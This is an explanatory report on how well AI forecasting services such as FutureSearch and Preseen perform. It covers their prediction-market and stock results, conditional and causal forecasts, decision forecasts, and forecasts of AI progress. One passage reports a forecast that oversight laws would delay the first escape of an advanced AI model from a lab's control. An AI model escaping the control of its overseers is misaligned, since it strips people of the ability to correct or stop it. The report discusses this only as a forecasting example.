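| FutureSearch, Kalshi | Real | June 9 to August 11, 2026 | +5.9% |
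| FutureSearch, Polymarket | Simulated | April 24 to August 11, 2026 | −19.6% |
| FutureSearch, S&P 500 shares | Simulated | August 5, 2025 to August 10, 2026 | +27.5% (index: +23.5%) |
| Preseen's founder, Kalshi | Real | Seven months | $35 to $2 million |

FutureSearch (2026) publishes its individual prediction-market bets, including the losing ones, and the real account's trades are public on Kalshi, so its record is unusually easy to check. The real account is the best evidence in principle, but as of August 11, 70 of its bets were still open and $3,745 of its $5,910 gain was unrealized.

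FutureSearch had written that its portfolio would rise if its forecasts were better than the market's and fall if they were worse, with "no ambiguity". One of its two simulated portfolios then rose and the other fell, although each won 53% of its settled bets.

The individual bets show how much depended on luck. The largest win, $26,609, came from the election for mayor of Seoul. FutureSearch gave Chong Won-oh an 87% chance of winning and the market price implied 90%, so FutureSearch bet against him at 10 cents a share. It estimated that each share was worth 13 cents, for an expected profit of about $890. Chong lost, and the bet made about thirty times its expected profit. Judging by how the listed bets add up, this bet belongs to the Polymarket portfolio, which would otherwise have lost about 46%. The largest win on Kalshi, $8,726, also came from a bet against an outcome that FutureSearch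 thought had a 92% chance of happening.

Bad luck can be just as concentrated. FutureSearch lost $14,099 on four bets that the United States and Iran would not reach a permanent peace deal by June 15, June 30, July 31 or December 31. These count as four losses in the record, but they all came from one mistaken view of the same negotiation.

In August 2025, FutureSearch forecast the revenue, profit margins and shareholder payouts of every S&P 500 company through 2035. It used these forecasts to estimate what each company was worth, then simulated buying the most undervalued company in each industry and betting against the less attractive half. It sold the forecasts to the public the same month, which gives some protection against later changes to them.

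FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports that by May 2026 the portfolio had an alpha (the return not explained by movements in the overall market) of 21% a year. By August, FutureSearch put the alpha at 10.9%. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, fell from 3.1 to 1.45, slightly below the index's 1.51.

One year is too short to distinguish an alpha of this size from luck. The portfolio's published volatility implies a 95% interval for the alpha of about −14% to 36%. The figures also leave out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against them. The portfolio moved partly with the market, tending to rise by about half a percent when the index rose by 1%. Share prices over one year are also weak evidence of whether forecasts of profits through 2035 are accurate.

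**Preseen.** The only evidence that Preseen's founder turned $35 into $2 million is what he told Scott Alexander in person. Alexander believes him but gives no dates, list of trades or account statement. The gain would require almost 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks. When Alexander asked whether he could do it again starting with the $2 million, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

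The story is plausible, and there is independent evidence that Preseen's forecasts are good. Its bot took third place in the spring Metaculus Cup and beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest on financial questions. These results are better evidence of accuracy than the profit, because the organisers published the scores and the other entrants answered the same questions.

### Why profit and accuracy differ

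A service can be less accurate than the market overall and still make money, if its owner can tell when a gap between its forecast and the market price is worth betting on. This is possible because a trader chooses which questions to bet on and how much to stake, whereas an accuracy test scores every question.

Choosing the largest disagreements is risky, though, since some are large only because the service made a mistake. In February, for example, FutureSearch gave OpenAI an 85% chance of having a top-ranked model in 2026, when the market price was 59 cents. If the 85% is correct, a share bought at that price has an expected profit of 26 cents. If FutureSearch's forecasts deserve only a third of the weight in an average with the market price, as the AIA Forecaster's did, the best estimate is 68% and the expected profit is 9 cents.

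Trading costs can turn a good forecast into a loss. Suppose a contract is really worth 45 cents. Buyers are offering 40 and sellers want 44, so the midpoint is 42. A service that estimates 45% is more accurate than the midpoint, but a trader who pays 44 cents plus a 2-cent fee loses a cent on average.

In a thin market, even a forecaster with a large advantage may earn very little. FutureSearch's biggest disagreement with Kalshi was over SpaceX's February launches. The simulation would have bet $4,167, but only $60 worth of shares was available at acceptable prices. A price that so few people are willing to trade at is also weak evidence about the probability, so beating it is less evidence of forecasting skill.

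An AI system can also profit from speed. Astral Codex Ten points out that a person might need hours to find a mispriced contract and work out what it is worth, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can check hundreds of markets a week. This advantage doesn't mean the system would answer a single question about next year better than a person would.

Finally, people who lose money rarely announce it. If 65,000 people each bet $35 on a fair coin toss and bet everything again after each win, about one of them would win 16 times in a row and have more than $2 million. That person could truthfully report the winnings, but they would not be evidence of skill. Preseen's success probably wasn't luck of this kind, but nobody can judge how unusual it is without knowing how many others tried and failed. It is therefore valuable that FutureSearch published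 its Polymarket losses.

### When to pay for a forecast if there is a price

If a market is busy and its rules match the user's question, the price is the best starting point. Paying a few dollars for a forecast makes sense only if it could change what the user does. Suppose a company will buy insurance if a risk is above 20%, and the market price is 35%. Even if the service's forecast were 5%, an average giving the market two thirds of the weight would be 25%, and the company would still buy. If the market price were 22%, a forecast of 10% would lower the average to 18%, and the company would no longer buy.

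A user who blends the two this way should leave the market price out of the question, or the price will count twice. The one-third weight is only a rough guide, since it comes from one system tested on markets from spring 2025.

A forecast is more useful when the market is thin, because the price may reflect a few small trades from days ago, or when the contract doesn't quite cover what the user wants to know. In the February run, FutureSearch listed two Kalshi contracts on whether the United States would take control of any part of Greenland. They were labelled "Before January 2027" and "Before 2027", which mean the same thing, but were priced at 41% and 15%. Either the rules differed in a way the labels didn't show, or at least one price was badly wrong. FutureSearch's forecasts were 10% and 7%. A user who had found only the first contract would have had good reason to read its rules and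 then pay for a separate forecast.

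## Questions the track record does not cover

Nearly all the questions behind these results concern public events, have precise criteria and resolve within a year. Many users want to know other things, such as what a grant would achieve or whether a project at their own company will finish on time. Alexander thinks the field now needs to learn how much accuracy falls on less traditional questions.

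### "If it happens" and "if we make it happen"

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens. Alexander's example, asked in 2025, is whether the US economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The person asking probably wants to know whether a Democratic win would *harm* the economy, which is a different question. Voters might elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad in 2026, and it might then stay bad whoever wins.

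Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy has a 40% chance of being bad in 2026. The Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is bad and a 40% chance if it is good. A bad 2026 leads to a bad 2027 70% of the time, a good 2026 does so 20% of the time, and the election makes no difference. The Democrats then win 56% of the time, and in 57% of those cases the economy was already bad. If the Republicans win, the figure is 18%. The conditional forecasts are:

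P(bad 2027, if the Democrats win) = 0.57 × 0.70 + 0.43 × 0.20 = 49%

P(bad 2027, if the Republicans win) = 0.18 × 0.70 + 0.82 × 0.20 = 29%

Both forecasts are correct, but the 20-point gap comes entirely from what the election result reveals about 2026.

Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. In this example, the system would forecast 2027 for each combination of winner and 2026 economy. It would then give the two economies their original weights of 40% and 60%, whichever party wins. The chance of a bad 2027 is then 40% for both parties (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.20), so the apparent effect disappears.

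Ten yes-or-no variables would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team. Forecasting them all at FutureSearch's prices would cost roughly $2,000 to $5,000. The method works only if the variables include everything important that affects both the election and the economy, and exclude anything the election itself changes, such as tax rates in 2027. Holding those constant would hide part of the election's effect. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies of how well it works.

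### Testing conditional forecasts

Around late 2025, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander, who gives no figures, says the systems didn't seem to fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement. They think AI is still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether it is better than the average smart person. The institute is preparing a new benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

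Testing conditional forecasts takes many questions, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, a tester who needs 200 outcomes has to write about 2,000 questions. Forecasts of what happens if the condition fails are easier to score, but they are nearly the same as ordinary forecasts.

Causal forecasts are even harder to test, since nobody can rerun an election with the other winner. The institute therefore plans to use Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game and play on many times, with and without one changed choice. Suppose players mostly build city walls when an enemy is close. In ordinary games, walled cities would then be lost more often than unwalled ones, but replays from the same save could still show that walls protect cities. In that case, a good forecaster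 should predict more losses among walled cities, and also predict that adding walls to a given city makes its loss less likely.

The real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but Alexander sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts should differ between the two. It might differ because a game's rules list everything that can affect a city, while a forecaster of real elections may not know which causes it has missed, so a good result in Freeciv would be encouraging but not conclusive.

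Nobody can yet score Mantic's November 2026 demonstration, which forecast 2027 revenue and earnings for 500 companies with and without each of 50 events. Half of its 100,000 forecasts will never have an outcome, because each event will either happen or not. The other 50,000 will be scored against the same 1,000 figures, so they are a much smaller test than 50,000 forecasts with separate outcomes would be.

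### Forecasts for someone making a decision

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how a conditional forecast can mislead a decision maker. It describes a test that asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if US legislation paused the training of frontier models before the end of 2026, and if it didn't. The answers were 62% with a pause and 8% without. A policymaker could easily misread these figures as showing that a pause would make such damage about eight times as likely.

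The model instead reasoned that only a severe shock could make this Congress pass such legislation, which it gave a 1.5% chance, and that the same shock could cause the damage. Together, the three figures imply that a pause has about an 11% chance if the disaster happens and a 0.6% chance if it doesn't. The 62% would be useful to an insurer, who should worry if a pause passes, but it wouldn't help a senator decide how to vote because it doesn't measure the effect of passing one.

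FutureSearch's alternative is to compare the options in a decision forecast, which it says gives causal answers when four conditions hold:

- One specific person or organisation is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts to wonder what would make the members agree.
- The decider supplies the context.
- The decision is soon, so the forecaster needn't guess how the world will change beforehand.
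- The decision is hard to reverse. Otherwise, "no" this month may just mean "yes" next month.

The system is the ordinary forecaster with extra instructions to imagine advising the decision maker in person, treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and count all the consequences, including other people's reactions. For example, the effect of a donation depends on whether it is public or anonymous, because a public grant may attract other donors. Users can change the assumptions, but FutureSearch warns that any text they enter replaces all the defaults, so they need to restate the ones they want to keep.

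In one example, FutureSearch forecasts how much a charge for driving into central Chicago would reduce weekday traffic in its first year. The median forecasts are 12.5% for a charge of $9 per entry, 17.8% for $15, and 7.0% for $9 at peak hours only. Chicago can adopt at most one of these charges, so the predicted differences between them can never be checked against actual results.

Grants fit the four conditions well, since a foundation decides soon, with the application in front of it, and can't easily get the money back. Laws fit them less well, because a legislature is not a single decider and can amend its laws. FutureSearch forecasts that mandatory incident reporting, a statutory investigator and real-time monitoring would delay the first escape of an advanced AI model from a lab's control by about thirteen and a half months, from a median of August 2028 to October 2029. This estimate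 deserves less trust than one about a grant. FutureSearch says it hasn't fixed the example of the training pause.

FutureSearch cites its forecaster's record on ordinary questions and its own reading of the rationales as evidence that decision forecasts work. But a forecaster can do well on ordinary questions and still miss the effect of a decision. Suppose a charity has a 30% chance of success without a grant and a 40% chance with one. A service that gives 35% for both is off by five percentage points, which adds only 0.0025 to its expected Brier score, but it wrongly implies that the grant would make no difference.

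Users should be careful when two options get the same forecast. This shows only that the agents found no connection between the choice and the outcome, and they may have missed one. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, however, treats nearly identical answers as a real finding that the condition doesn't affect the outcome.

A foundation with more good applicants than it could fund could run a proper test. It could choose among the borderline applicants by lottery, then compare the difference in outcomes between the funded and unfunded groups with the difference the service forecast. With a lottery, the funded applicants wouldn't be chosen for being more promising.

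### Distant and unprecedented events

Services that have existed for only a few years have no record on questions that take ten years to resolve. A forecast made in 2026 about 2040 cannot be scored until 2040, and by then the system that made it will probably no longer be in use.

Good results on short questions are also weak evidence of accuracy on long ones, because small errors accumulate. Suppose an event has a 2% chance each year and a forecaster thinks the chance is 1%. Over one year, the mistake adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, which is too little for any contest to detect. Over fourteen years, the true probability is 25% and the forecaster's yearly estimate implies 13%, so the mistake adds about 130 times as much to the expected score.

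Base rates are weak evidence about unprecedented events. If something has never happened in 20 comparable cases, its chance in the next one could be close to zero or as high as 14%, since an event with a 14% chance would still have a 5% chance of not occurring in any of the 20. The agent must then rely on argument to choose a probability, and its choice of comparable cases may determine the result.

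Astral Codex Ten offers a reason for optimism about some long-range questions. A close sports match depends heavily on chance, so even a perfect analyst would often be wrong. But whether cheap AI labour will replace human workers or make them more productive may depend mostly on existing facts about technology and economics, so a sufficiently intelligent forecaster could work most of it out. This is a reason to expect better systems to improve a lot on such questions, though it isn't evidence that today's systems are good at them.

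### AI progress

AI itself is the subject on which skilled forecasters have most conspicuously failed. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
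| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes people | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
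| AI solves an open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was even further off. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or GDP by now.

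These errors are less independent than they look in a table. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a value halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, so many of the forecasts were too low for the same reason.

Status-quo reasoning works badly here because only the rate of growth has stayed steady. If a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who expects another two points every six months will predict 10% two years after the first score, while one who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32%. Todd says he had failed to appreciate this and that his forecasts improved once he corrected the mistake. Assuming continued doubling would have done better over this period, but it eventually fails too, because a score can't keep doubling all the way to 100%.

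Forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems show a different weakness. These are seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. On September 8, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow.

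A base rate would have made the forecast even lower. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 26 years, which suggests a chance of about 2% for the remaining half of the year. But that record came from people working at human speed, and no earlier year included an effort comparable to OpenAI's. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

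The wording also mattered. AI has since helped solve several of the Millennium Prize problems, but no one has claimed the prizes, and OpenAI said it wouldn't seek one. A question about whether an AI company would *receive* a prize in 2026 would therefore probably resolve No, even though the mathematical achievement most people had in mind has happened.

Some experts told Alexander that they see no special problem with forecasting AI. A single surprise after a 5% forecast proves little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also gives a more favourable picture. The median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close for two other benchmarks. The main miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points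 too low.

The two sets of results are partly compatible. Epoch AI's respondents expected FrontierMath to reach 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, forecasting that August, expected only 32% a year later. It was therefore possible to forecast AI progress, but a good general record didn't ensure that someone would do it well. The evidence that AI progress is especially hard to forecast is strongest for mathematics, where the errors were very large.

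Skill at forecasting AI's abilities may not extend to political questions about AI. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Cleo Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier essay that predicted the course of AI year by year, and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up but its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Forecasters can predict benchmark scores by extending a trend, but there may be no similar trend for a vote in Congress.

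In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes asking two services for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that has put much of its money and effort into such a treaty, and he set the forecasts aside because he considered the question outside the range that AI forecasters are probably good at. He noted that AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters on the future of AI. But a treaty depends on two governments, and if Nardo is right, expertise in AI is less help there. The services' figures could easily be several times too high or too low, but a strong presumption against an unprecedented treaty is reasonable.

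### Questions inside an organisation

None of the published tests uses an organisation's private data, so nobody knows whether adding such data makes forecasts more accurate as well as narrower.

Research agents have some disadvantages in forecasting a company's internal projects. Much of their strength comes from reading more public documents than a person would, but the public record rarely contains the history of a company's late projects. They therefore depend on what the user tells them, and a manager who wants a project to continue may describe it too favourably. Agents usually can't check the manager's account against other sources the way they can check a politician's claim. People inside the company can also change the outcome, for example by moving staff onto a project that is falling behind.

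Private questions are useful for testing because the answers are unlikely to be available to the model. A company with 200 finished projects could collect what it had written about each one at the start, submit those documents, and score the forecasts against the known completion dates. This avoids much of the leakage that spoils public backtests. The person who picks the documents shouldn't know how the projects ended, or hindsight could affect the choice. Staff time would probably cost more than the forecasts.

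### Forecasts that change the outcome

In contests, forecasts rarely affect the events in question. A forecast that many people trust might. Suppose that a bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, but depositors withdraw money when they see a high probability. If the published forecast is *p*, the true chance becomes:

P(failure) = 0.05 + 0.8*p*

If a service publishes 5%, the true chance rises to 9%. If it then publishes 9%, the chance rises to about 12%. The process stops at 25%, where the forecast and the true chance agree. A service that gave 25% in many such cases would be perfectly calibrated, so its scores would look excellent even though its forecasts had made the failures five times as likely.

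A forecast can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts. If a company reads that a strike is 60% likely and raises its pay offer, the chance may fall to 30%. The forecast was useful, but its score will probably be worse than if the company had ignored it. The company should ask whether it acted on the forecasts before judging a service by its score on such questions.

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) points out that people often make predictions to shape the future. He is uneasy about highly accurate forecasts from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. He cites Carissa Véliz, who wrote a book on prediction and power and argues that you can be certain where someone will be tomorrow only if you force them to go there. In the bank example, a service that had bet on the bank failing could make money by publishing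 a 25% forecast, and its calibration would not reveal a problem.

Harford also thinks that people lose something when they buy a forecast instead of making one. A planning exercise makes experts and decision makers think together about what could happen, much as writing an essay makes the writer think. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes finding that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A service that matches the best human forecasters can replace the forecasts these exercises produce, but not their effects on the people who take part.

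If many people rely on the same few services, they could also make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 100 importers must each decide whether to stock up before a possible port closure, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging the risk. If they judge independently, about 10 will be wrong, and rarely more than 16. If they all follow one service that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the average is still 10, but one time in ten all 100 will be caught without stock. Each importer's own risk is the same either way, so none has much reason to avoid the shared service.

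Switching to a rival service helps less than it seems to, because the services mostly build on the same few companies' models, whose errors overlap. Prediction markets offer some protection against these shared errors, but that protection weakens as more traders use the same services. When a market price agrees with a service's forecast, it may just reflect bets by that service's other customers.
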